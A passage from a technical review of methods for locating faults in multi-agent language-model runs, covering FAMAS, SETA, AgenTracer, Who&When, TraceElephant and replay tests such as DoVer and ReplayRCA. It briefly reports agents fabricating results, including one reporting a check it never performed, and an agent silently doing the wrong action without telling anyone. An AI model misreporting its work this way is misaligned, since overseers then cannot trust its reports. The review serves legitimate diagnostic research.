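K = ½ × [n_cf / (n_cf + n_uf) + n_cf / (n_cf + n_cs)]

FAMAS score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

The formula changes the plain score in four ways:

- In K, a run in which the action occurs f times counts as 0.9^(f − 1) instead of 1, so repetition within a run adds no extra weight there.
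- α = 1 + log(f₀) / log(1/0.9), where f₀ is the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run. It raises the score of an action that the team kept repeating.
- β is the action's share of everything its agent did across all runs.
- γ is the share of the agent's runs that include the action.

The last two factors compare an action with the rest of its own agent's activity, because an agent that seldom acts could otherwise be overlooked among busier ones.

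The new factors can also mislead. For the ten accounts runs, suppose the retriever performed 20 actions, seven of which were table lookups, each in a different run. The lookup has K = 0.93, β = 0.35 and γ = 0.7, so it scores 2.13. Suppose also that the planner wrote one similar plan per run and did nothing else. The plan has K = 0.80, β = 1 and γ = 1, so it scores 3.20. The planner now ranks first because it performs only one kind of action.

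Repetition affects the score even more. With the published settings, α rises from 1 to 7.6 when an action occurs twice in the failed run, whereas β and γ together can at most quadruple the score. This helps when the web agent repeats the same bad search, but it could also inflate the score of a coordinator that repeats routine instructions. On Who&When, the full formula located more faults than Ochiai or Kulczynski2 alone, so those traces seem to fit its assumptions better than the accounts example does.

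If every rerun fails, FAMAS has no passing runs to compare with the failures, so it can rank actions only by how often they occur. The accounts tool drops the heading every time, so nearly every rerun of the revenue question would fail. Comparing runs of different questions, as in the ten-run example, would be more informative. Grouping can also hide a fault if the model labels copying a table with its heading and copying it without the heading as the same action. The whole process took an average of 38 minutes for each short trace and 248 minutes for each long one.

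### Changing the inputs

A developer can make runs differ deliberately instead of waiting for them to differ by chance. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) runs a system on an input, alters the input slightly, and runs it again. For each component, the developer has written rules about how the two outputs should compare. For example, an object detector should still find the same objects in roughly the same places after software adds snow to a photograph. With these rules, the developer doesn't need to know the correct output.

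A test fails if any component breaks a rule. The method then calculates a failure contribution for each component, and divides it by the total to get a share of the blame:

FC_i = failing tests in which component i breaks a rule / all failing tests

Blame share of i = FC_i / (sum of FC over all components)

Suppose 40 tests of the accounts team fail. The retriever breaks a rule in 30 of them, the calculator in 20 and the reviewer in 10. Dividing these counts by 40 gives failure contributions of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 1.50, gives blame shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. The published algorithm also counts it against a component when that component runs on only one of the two inputs.

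These shares measure how unstable a component is, which isn't always the same as how faulty it is. The accounts tool returns 48,200 without its label however the user words the question, so its outputs are consistent and it would receive no blame. The calculator could receive some of the retriever's blame, because its output changes whenever the retriever sends it a different figure. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their traces show observed dependencies rather than causal ones, and that the rules may miss some faults.

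SETA was tested on image classifiers, a railway camera system and text-recognition software, not on teams of language-model agents. Every run was deterministic, so any difference came from the altered input. An agent team's answers can differ even when the input stays the same, and SETA would blame components for some of that random variation. The shares of blame published for the railway system should also add up to 1 by definition, but they total 0.25 under one type of image noise and 1.05 under changes in brightness.

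### Training a model on known faults

A language model might locate faults from traces better if it were trained on many failures with known causes. Labelling these traces by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected runs from six agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and used two methods to produce more than 2,000 labelled failures.

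For each failed run, an analyser model received the trace, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, it proposed a small correction to one action, and the system reran everything after that action. If the new run failed, the analyser moved on to the next step. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled as the fault.

In successful runs, a program chose a step at random, and a model corrupted the action at that step. The system then reran the steps after it. If the new run failed, the system labeled the corrupted step as the fault.

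The researchers used these examples to train a small model with eight billion parameters. For each trace, the model proposed eight answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer in the wrong format scored zero. Otherwise the score was

R = 0.5 × exp(−d²/2) + 0.5 × a

where d is the distance in steps between the model's answer and the label, and a is 1 if it named the right agent and 0 if not. An exact answer scores 1. The right agent with a step that is off by one scores 0.80, and the wrong agent with a step that is off by one scores 0.30. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can find the exact step. Once trained, it reads a trace in a single pass and needs no reruns.

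In an example the researchers chose, a team had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. An ordinary model blamed a code error at step 6. The trained model blamed step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. This mistake only became apparent from evidence at step 11. The harmful step in the accounts team's error also looks normal when it happens.

Some labels may be wrong, and the trained model may learn their errors. The analyser has the correct answer, and although it is instructed not to reveal the full solution, its corrections could still reveal part of it. In the accounts run, it might "correct" the planner at step 1 by adding a reminder that the figures are in thousands. The run would then succeed, and the planner would be labelled as the faulty component even though it did nothing wrong.

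Chance successes also bias labels towards the start of a trace, because the published algorithm reruns once per step and stops at the first success. Suppose the real fault is at step 10 and an unchanged rerun would succeed one time in five. Even if the first nine corrections have no effect, the probability that at least one of their reruns succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The algorithm would therefore usually label an earlier step as the fault.

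*Aegis* (2025) reduces the role of chance by starting from successful runs with the model's randomness turned off. It either alters an agent's input or replaces its output, and can do this to several agents in the same run. The label lists every planted fault, so it will accurately record the changes, but if one of two planted faults was harmless, that fault is still labeled a cause.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

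A planted fault is usually a single, distinct change to a run that was otherwise going well. Natural failures are often messier. In 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a check it had never performed. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure. Training on one planted fault per run gives a model no examples of such cases, and its answer format allows only one step.

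*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose broken data pipelines, compares 258 test runs with planted faults against ten real incidents, which three models each attempted twice. Almost all the real incidents were mistakes in the pipeline's logic that produced no error message. The planted faults included structural damage, and some produced visible errors. The distributions of fault types in the two sets differed by 1.0 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which suggests that planted faults can still help to compare methods, but two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six.

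Researchers who plant faults also choose where to plant them. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) points out that research on failure attribution mostly attributes failures to agents' actions or reasoning. But a tool can also time out or return a plausible but corrupted result, a prompt can exceed the model's length limit, and a message can go to the wrong agent. The paper plants faults in all of these places and records the timing, inputs, outputs and status of each call. Timing and status would help with a tool that crashes or responds slowly. But the accounts tool responds promptly and reports success, so the only sign of its fault is in the content, which is missing a heading from the original report.

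## How accurate localization is, and how reliable the labels are

Researchers evaluate a localization method by comparing its answers with labels that people or programs have attached to failed runs. Much of this work uses Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. Scores on it have risen considerably since then, but later researchers have found that many of its labels are open to dispute.

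### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of tasks that require web research and tool use. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent directs a fixed team designed by people. CaptainAgent traces have at most ten turns, while Magentic-One traces average 52 and can reach 130.

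Several annotators read the traces independently and then settled their disagreements through discussion. They labeled each trace with one responsible agent and one step, the earliest decisive error. They worked from the text and did not rerun the tasks to check whether correcting the step would have led to success.

Agent accuracy is the share of traces in which a method identifies the labelled agent. Step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step, with no credit for a neighbouring one. Identifying the step is harder because one agent may act many times in a run.

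In 2025, the best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these results for models that simply received the trace and gave an answer:

| Model | Short traces: agent | Short traces: step | Long traces: agent | Long traces: step |
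|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The short traces are the automatically generated ones from CaptainAgent, and the long traces are the hand-crafted ones from Magentic-One. On the long traces, Opus 5 usually found the right agent, but in almost half the cases it then picked the wrong step from that agent.

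The percentages in the table are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which implies test sets of 63 short traces and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. One trace changes a score by 1.6 points in the short set and 3.6 points in the long set. Opus 4.8 scores higher than Opus 5 at finding the faulty step in long traces by only one correct answer, 11 to 10. For 10 correct answers out of 28, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 54%. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be sampling error, but the test sets are too small to show which of these models is best.

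### What the activations of small models contain

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models give wrong answers because they lack the necessary information or because they fail to use it. They studied seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They passed each trace through a model and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes, at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that gives each step a score:

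s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ is the list of activations after rescaling, and w and b are values fitted to traces with known labels. The probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

The probe had higher step accuracy than every prompting procedure for all seven models, on both short and long traces. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found 47.6% of the faulty steps in short traces and 28.6% in long ones, while the best prompting procedure found 14.3% and 7.1%.

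The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the probe alone can't support a claim that strong. Unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from labelled examples. If annotators tend to blame certain agents or parts of a trace, a probe could learn that habit without diagnosing anything. The researchers also trained probes at two places in every layer of each model. Choosing the best of so many probes would inflate the score on 28 traces unless they chose it using separate data.

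A further experiment, called grafting, changes the model's own answer. It uses attention heads, which are small parts of the model that select which earlier text to use. The method finds the heads that tend to attend to the faulty step in training examples, and the heads that contribute most to the step number in the model's answer. On a new trace, it takes a vote among the first group to choose a step, then pushes the second group towards that step's number. This raised the Qwen model's step accuracy on short traces from 14.3% to 30.2%, so at least some of the information was usable. On long traces, the model got only one more trace right.

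None of the small models' probes matched the accuracy of Opus 5's ordinary answers on either set. The method is appealing mainly because a small model is cheap to run, so a team could use one to check every failure.

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a more elaborate network on the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model. They found that raw final-layer activations did little to separate faulty steps from the rest, so their network selects informative layers, compares each step with the average step in successful runs, and processes the whole trace before ranking the steps. They trained it on 2,540 other runs, without any Who&When labels.

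### Planted faults in Who&When Pro

*Who&When Pro* avoids human labels altogether. Its builders take a successful run, replay it exactly up to a chosen step and plant a failure there. They made 12,326 failed runs in this way, from 26 benchmarks that cover text, images and video. Jin and colleagues tested their method on 1,251 of the text traces and on Who&When itself:

| Method | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | Who&When Pro, text |
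|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

The figures are for step accuracy. ReCast had an advantage on Who&When Pro because it trained on other traces from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna had no such training, yet its score also doubled when it read one step at a time. Random guessing also scores higher on the benchmark because there are fewer steps to choose from, but this explains only part of the rise.

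Two other explanations are plausible. The labels are cleaner because the builders know where they planted the fault, and planted faults may be easier to see than natural ones. Reading one step at a time helps much more on Who&When Pro than on Who&When, which suggests that many planted faults look wrong even without the later steps. A tool result like the accounts team's bare 48,200 doesn't look wrong on its own. For these reasons, developers may not get 91% accuracy on natural failures.

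### Full traces and partial traces

Who&When records what each agent produced, but not the full prompt and context it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably locate the fault from these outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, also records each step's input, the tool logs, the agents' configuration and the system's code. It has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software.

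They tested the value of this extra information by removing it. With full traces, their best method that only reads the trace found the right step 30% of the time. With outputs only, it managed 17%. Chen and colleagues report this as a gain of up to 76.5%, which is relative:

(0.30 − 0.17) / 0.17 = 0.765

The absolute gain was 13 percentage points, or about 29 more correct answers in 220 traces. Agent accuracy rose from 54% to 66%, a relative gain of 22%. Step accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs and to 23% without the configuration and code, so the inputs mattered more. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the October 2026 results, so the gap could be different now.

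For the accounts team, recording the tool's code would help, since a diagnosing model could find the instruction that drops the heading. Recording the calculator's input would not help.

In TraceElephant, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the diagnosing model did not have the correct answer or, for software tasks, the test results. A deployed team that repairs itself often won't have these either. Accuracy also depended heavily on where the fault was. In Magentic-One, it was 8% for early faults, 19% for those in the middle and 52% for late ones. This fits the tendency of models to pick the step where the problem becomes visible.

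Some TraceElephant scores are based on only part of each trace. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* discards the recorded context in its experiments to match the format of the traces in Who&When. A developer comparing published scores needs to check which version the researchers used.

### Disputed labels in Who&When

Before testing suspected faults by intervening in the run, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *DoVer*) tried to reproduce the low scores on Who&When. They numbered the steps in the trace and added a short reminder of the instructions that the annotators had followed. With these two small changes to the prompt, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long traces rose from 6% to 24%. The original score apparently depended partly on whether the model could count steps and guess what the annotators meant by a decisive error.

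They then re-examined 29 runs on GAIA questions and considered the label uncertain in 14. Model accuracy differed sharply between the two groups:

| Model | 14 uncertain cases | 15 certain cases | All 29, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% | 31% |

The weighted averages can be calculated from the other two columns. GPT-5 did better on the certain cases but slightly worse overall, so doubtful labels can reverse the ranking of two models, though with so few cases this reversal may be chance. The gap between certain and uncertain cases may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared model answers with the labels while looking for problems, and a mismatch could have made a label seem more doubtful.

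They found three sources of uncertainty, and some cases had more than one:

- In nine cases, the team made several attempts within one run, each with its own mistake.
- In five, the fault lay in coordination between agents.
- In seven, the researchers could find no clear error at the labelled step.

One run shows the first two problems together. The team made four attempts to find a web page, first by scrolling and then by using a calendar. During the second attempt, the coordinating agent told the web agent to click a control that did not exist. The web agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, and correcting either mistake would not settle which of the four attempts should count as decisive.

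A label can also be wrong because it has to name an agent. In a set of Magentic-One runs with failure labels, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identifies 25 in which no agent produced the final answer. The model provider's content filter had blocked a call by the coordinating agent, and the experiment script then printed an answer of its own. The labels name the coordinating agent in four of these runs and another agent, usually the web agent, in the other 21. A diagnosing model that correctly identified the script would get no credit. An editor that relied on the labels would rewrite the web agent's prompt, although the fault that ended the run was in the harness.

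### Agreement between annotators

For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured how well three experienced annotators agreed before they discussed the traces. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, so on steps they disagreed 36% as much as chance would predict. The procedure then required them to discuss the uncertain cases until everyone accepted a single answer, which is why the final labels are unanimous. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also hide cases where two answers were reasonable.

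Agreement can be lower when annotators are free to answer that they see no mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators gave exactly the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs. One found no mistake in 11 of the runs, and the other found none in seven. The researchers also continued runs from different points to estimate the chance of success. That chance did not drop at five of the ten human-labelled steps they tested, so the step a careful reader picks may not be the one that caused the failure.

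Judging whether each step is correct may be easier than choosing a single cause of the failure. For the benchmark in *CatchBench* (2026), annotators marked 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, with 89.1% agreement. That percentage isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with an alpha of 0.64.

In and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from disagreement. In March 2026, they released MP-Bench, the benchmark behind the expert disagreements described earlier. They argue that language models had scored badly on Who&When because it accepts only one answer. They keep every step that at least one of three experts marked as a cause of failure, and rank the steps by how many experts chose them. A language model reads the trace three times, and its answers form a second ranking. The score compares the two:

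DCG = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the model's ranking / DCG of the best possible ranking

In this formula, i is a position in the ranking and gᵢ is the value of the step placed there, which is higher if more experts chose that step. A correct choice counts for more near the top of the ranking.

Suppose all three experts mark the accounts tool's result at step 3, two mark the calculator at step 4, and one marks the reviewer at step 5. If g is the number of experts who marked a step, the best ranking has a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. A model that ranks step 4 first, then step 3, then step 5 gets 4.39, for an nDCG of 0.92. Who&When would score its first choice as wrong.

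On the long traces in MP-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an nDCG of 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On the short traces, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier results reflected the benchmark's assumptions rather than a lack of ability in the models. The point about assumptions is well supported, but ruling out a lack of ability goes too far, because a score of 0.44 leaves plenty of room for error and nDCG can be generous. In the accounts example, a model that reversed the experts' order would still score 0.79 because it found all three steps. Such a ranking is useful to a person with time to check several steps, but less useful to an editor that acts on the first one.

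### Inconsistent labels in TRAIL

TRAIL is another common benchmark, with 148 traces and 841 labelled errors in more than 20 categories. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) found several problems with TRAIL's labels.

In one trace, a model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators attached the error to the tool call at two points and attached the same error to the model's output at two later points. The label determines what the editor changes during self-repair, so if the error is attached to the tool, the editor may rewrite working code. The better repair is probably to give the model clearer instructions for calling the tool, although making the tool handle bad arguments better might also help.

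The error categories also overlap. TRAIL has one category for deviating from the task and another for doing something other than the task. In one case, a model skipped a search it had planned and answered from memory, and the annotators gave that action both labels, one with high severity and the other with medium. Madvil and colleagues also found explanations that contradicted the text the annotators had marked.

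The same researchers, from the company Deepchecks, used TRAIL to test their own evaluation framework. On GAIA traces, GPT-5.4 had a localization accuracy of 0.292 when it read each trace whole and 0.823 when the framework had it judge each step separately. On software-repair traces, accuracy rose from 0.070 to 0.860. Judging steps separately clearly helped, but accuracy here is the share of flagged steps that match a labelled error, which differs from accuracy on Who&When. A method isn't penalized for errors it misses, and because traces have almost six labelled errors on average, each flagged step has more chances to match one.

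### What a low score can mean

A method can score badly because it is poor, because the trace lacks the necessary information, or because the question has several right answers. All three can happen with the accounts team's trace. A poor procedure, such as halving the trace, might discard step 3 too early. Even a careful reader would need the source document or the tool's code to tell whether the report's heading reached the tool. A model that chose step 3 would be right or wrong depending on which definition the annotators used.

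Changing one condition at a time can help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy rises when the same model receives the agents' inputs, the trace was incomplete. If it rises when the same model reads the same trace with a different procedure, the original procedure was at fault. If several experts with full traces still choose different steps, the label is probably too narrow. In most benchmarks, a mixture of these problems accounts for the gap between a score and 100%.

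Disputed labels also limit how high a diagnostic method can score. Suppose a perfect diagnostician always found a defensible step in the 29 runs that Ma and colleagues re-examined. It would match the labels in all 15 certain cases. If it matched half of the 14 uncertain ones, it would score 22/29, or 76%. Its other seven answers would count as errors, but they would do little harm to a self-repairing team if the chosen steps were also valid places to make a repair. A wrong answer from a poor method is worse, because the editor may then change a component that had nothing to do with the failure.

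### From an average to a single diagnosis

A self-repairing agent system needs an estimate of how likely a particular diagnosis is to be correct, and a benchmark average can be misleading for this purpose. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the average of the accuracies for early, middle and late faults is about 26%. That is too high for a fault in the initial plan, where accuracy was 8%, and too low for a late fault. The system also can't tell in advance which figure applies, because when the fault occurred is part of what it is trying to find out.

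Every trace in Who&When has a fault to find, but in practice some reported failures will come from a broken task or an incorrect answer key. If 20% did, a method that always names a step and is right on 50.8% of the rest would be right at most 41% of the time overall.

Repeated answers from one model are weak evidence for a diagnosis, because the model can make the same mistake each time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* reports that some judging models gave the same answer three times on only five or six of 20 traces, while others did so on 15 or 19. Two GPT-6 judges agreed exactly on 52 of 57 traces, so asking both adds little to asking one. A study by In and colleagues found more disagreement between different models than between repeated answers from the same one, and got its best results by combining models from different families. Agreement between models from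 different families should count for more, though they can still share a mistake if the trace leaves out the cause.

A team would need calibrated confidence, meaning that about 80% of the diagnoses given 80% confidence turn out to be correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They ask researchers either to test each diagnosis by intervening in the run or to use a method whose calibration has been checked on cases tested that way. Checking calibration requires many more cases than the long traces in Who&When can provide. If a method were right on eight of ten diagnoses given 80% confidence, its true accuracy at that confidence level could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

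## Testing a suspected fault by changing it and replaying the run

A diagnosis read from a trace is a claim about how the run would have gone if a step had been different. Blaming the retrieval tool's result at step 3 of the accounts run means claiming that the team would have answered correctly if that result had included "in thousands". The trace records only what happened without those words, so Ma and colleagues treat such a diagnosis as an untested hypothesis. A developer can test it with a replay that restores the run to step 3, adds the missing words to the tool's result, and lets the calculator and reviewer continue from there.

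### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

Ma and colleagues automated this test in a system named DoVer, short for "do-then-verify". It has four stages:

1. Divide the trace. A model finds each point where the team made a new plan and cuts the trace there. Each piece is one attempt, made up of a plan and the work that followed it.
2. Propose a fault. For each attempt, a model names one agent and one step, and gives a reason.
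3. Write a correction. A model rewrites either the coordinating agent's plan or its instruction to another agent.
4. Replay. The system restores the run to the suspected step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times, because the outcome can vary.

Because the trace is divided, a run with several mistakes doesn't need a single label. Requiring one had made many Who&When cases doubtful. DoVer changes only the coordinating agent's messages, not tools or code.

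A diagnosis is confirmed if at least two of the three replays complete the task. Otherwise, a model judges whether the agents carried out the correction and how many of the milestones in a human solution they reached. If they carried it out in at least two replays and advanced by a milestone, the diagnosis is partly confirmed. If they carried it out without such progress, it is refuted. All other cases are inconclusive.

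The table gives results for web tasks from AssistantBench and GAIA, and for school-level maths problems from GSMPlus. Magentic-One ran the web tasks, and another agent framework, AG2, ran the maths problems.

| Tasks | Attempts tested | Successful replays | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
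| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Ma and colleagues report that DoVer recovered 18% to 28% of failures on the web tasks and 49% on GSMPlus, and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the diagnoses. The recovery figures are shares of tested attempts, not of whole failed runs. On the web tasks, a failed run contained 2.5 to 4 attempts on average, so the share of runs with at least one recovered attempt could be higher. On GSMPlus, DoVer produced corrections for only 141 of the 214 failed runs, and the 49% excludes the other 73.

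In one refuted case, the team of agents had to find a train's arrival time. The diagnosing model blamed the web agent for not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. DoVer told the agent to open the file, but the agent had the same file open again and the team still failed. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

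A correction can fail even when the suspected step is at fault, so "refuted" is sometimes too strong a label. The model may have found the right step but written a poor replacement. The fault may also be joint, in which case its minimal repair family contains only pairs of steps, and correcting one step alone does not fix the run.

A confirmed diagnosis can also be wrong, because the models that propose the fault and write the correction both receive the right answer to the task, as AgenTracer's analyser does. The correction prompt forbids the model to include that answer, but knowing it could still steer the correction towards a solution the agents would not have found.

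### Recovery by chance

The main objection to these results is that some of the replays might have succeeded without any correction. DoVer's published results include no unchanged replays, so they can't show how many. Suppose a run recovers in 40% of replays whatever anyone does to the suspected step. The probability of at least two successes in three replays is then

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

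DoVer would therefore confirm about a third of the worthless diagnoses of such runs.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much outcomes change without any repair. They ran 200 web tasks on three agent frameworks and collected 536 failures. Restarting the whole task, with up to three attempts and no feedback, succeeded for 6.90% of them. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer before each new attempt succeeded for 4.29%, and having a separate agent criticise the answer succeeded for 3.73%. A developer who tried only reflection might have credited it with repairing 23 failures, even though restarting without feedback would have resolved 37.

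They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat.

A rerun can reach the accepted answer without fixing anything. In one task, the team had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. It never obtained the weather records. In a plain rerun it answered 30%, noting that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

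The study's own repair method, which uses a replay system named SymTrace, did much better than repetition. It looks for a step with a visible symptom, such as a repeated action or a broken constraint, then replays from there with an instruction aimed at that symptom. With one replay per failure, it succeeded in 20.15% of cases, compared with 3.73% for intervening at a random step without information about symptoms and 1.31% for intervening at the last step. Chance recovery from an arbitrary step is thus too rare to explain the gain. But the method had both a better-chosen step and a more specific instruction, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

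### Subtracting an unchanged replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with chance recovery by replaying the same step twice over, once with a change and once without. The unchanged version is a placebo replay. Let aₜ be the original action at step t, a′ the replacement, and k the number of replays of each kind. Let Yⱼ be 1 if replay j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimated effect of the correction is

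effect = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Later steps can vary in both sets of replays, so luck after step t raises both success rates and tends to cancel out.

Suppose the accounts team's reviewer now sometimes rejects $48,200 as implausible and sends the retriever back to the report. A diagnosing model wrongly identifies the planner as the faulty component. A developer replaces the plan with a more detailed one, replays the run ten times and gets six correct answers. Ten replays with the original plan give four. The estimated effect of the new plan is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, not 0.6, because the reviewer often gets the error corrected even with the original plan.

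Even a difference of 0.2 could be noise, because with ten replays of each kind its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.63. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between recovery rates of 60% and 40%, the developer would need about 97 replays of each kind. Large differences take far fewer replays to detect, so placebo replays are most practical for failures that rarely recover unaided.

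Chance recovery can also shift the blame towards early steps, as it can in AgenTracer's labels. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem for a method that has the model choose its action again at one step and then lets the run continue. If the accounts developer did this to the planner's step, the reviewer would also get another chance to catch the error. Some replays would succeed for that reason, and the planner would appear to have caused the failure. Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step at which choosing again still clearly improves the outcome.

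In the original accounts run, that rule would miss the tool because the tool drops the heading every time, so rerunning it changes nothing. The developer has to replace the tool's output instead. Shah's software also allows this, but Shah has so far checked its blame estimates only on small artificial models with known causes.

### What ReplayRCA found

Canale and Soulis used placebo replays to compare 13 language models at diagnosing failed runs. The runs came from smaller agents that did office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls. Each diagnosing model read a complete failed run, chose one step and supplied one replacement action. The software removed or shortened free text in that action so the model could not use it to send the agent a plan.

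To select persistent failures, the researchers kept a run only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and at most one of five unchanged replays from the run's first irreversible action succeeded. This left 62 failures. For each diagnosis, they ran five replays with the replacement action and five with the original.

Grok 4.7 had the largest average effect, at 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest, at 32.3 points. No difference between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's effect rose to 47.4 points at a higher setting. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

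Replaying from a random step with nothing changed cannot diagnose a fault, but it still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Compared with the placebo, its estimated effect was −0.6 points. The 27.7% success rate was much higher than the 3.5% average for unchanged replays from the first irreversible action, probably because an earlier restart lets the agent redo its research. A placebo therefore has to start from the same step as the correction, since a run's general recovery rate could be far too high or too low as a baseline.

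One 44-step run shows how much the choice of action matters. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the automatic check found that its email was missing or incomplete.

| Models | Change | Successes with change | Successes without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, including Grok 4.7 | Rewrote the email at step 43 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Looked up an order at step 34 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 points |
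| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Changed a refund at step 42 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 points |

Gemini's change came one step before the most successful change, but it altered a refund that the check had not flagged. A benchmark that credits nearby steps would have scored it as nearly correct, although the replays suggest that the change did harm.

Agreement about the faulty step was also an imperfect guide to repair, since a model can pick a sensible step to change without knowing what change to make. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular among the other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but it ranked eighth for repair. The correlation between the agreement and repair rankings was 0.43.

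Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs as they happened and intervene at most once, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's effect was 30.6 points when it watched and 45.2 when it diagnosed afterwards. Three other models showed no clear difference. All these results come from one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single agent model, so the method will probably carry over to other systems better than the specific numbers will.

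### Matched replays in seven settings

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, ran changed and unchanged replays on a wider range of agent teams. They looked for local errors that had not decided the outcome by themselves, such as a failed tool call or an invented fact. They restored the run to the point of each error and continued it with either the original step or a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often these replays made a failed run succeed, based on 50 failed runs in each setting.

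| Team and tasks | Unchanged | Corrected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| AG2, MMLU exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, MMLU exam questions | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| AG2, OlympiadBench contest problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| AG2, GSMPlus maths problems | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
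| Magentic-One, GAIA web tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

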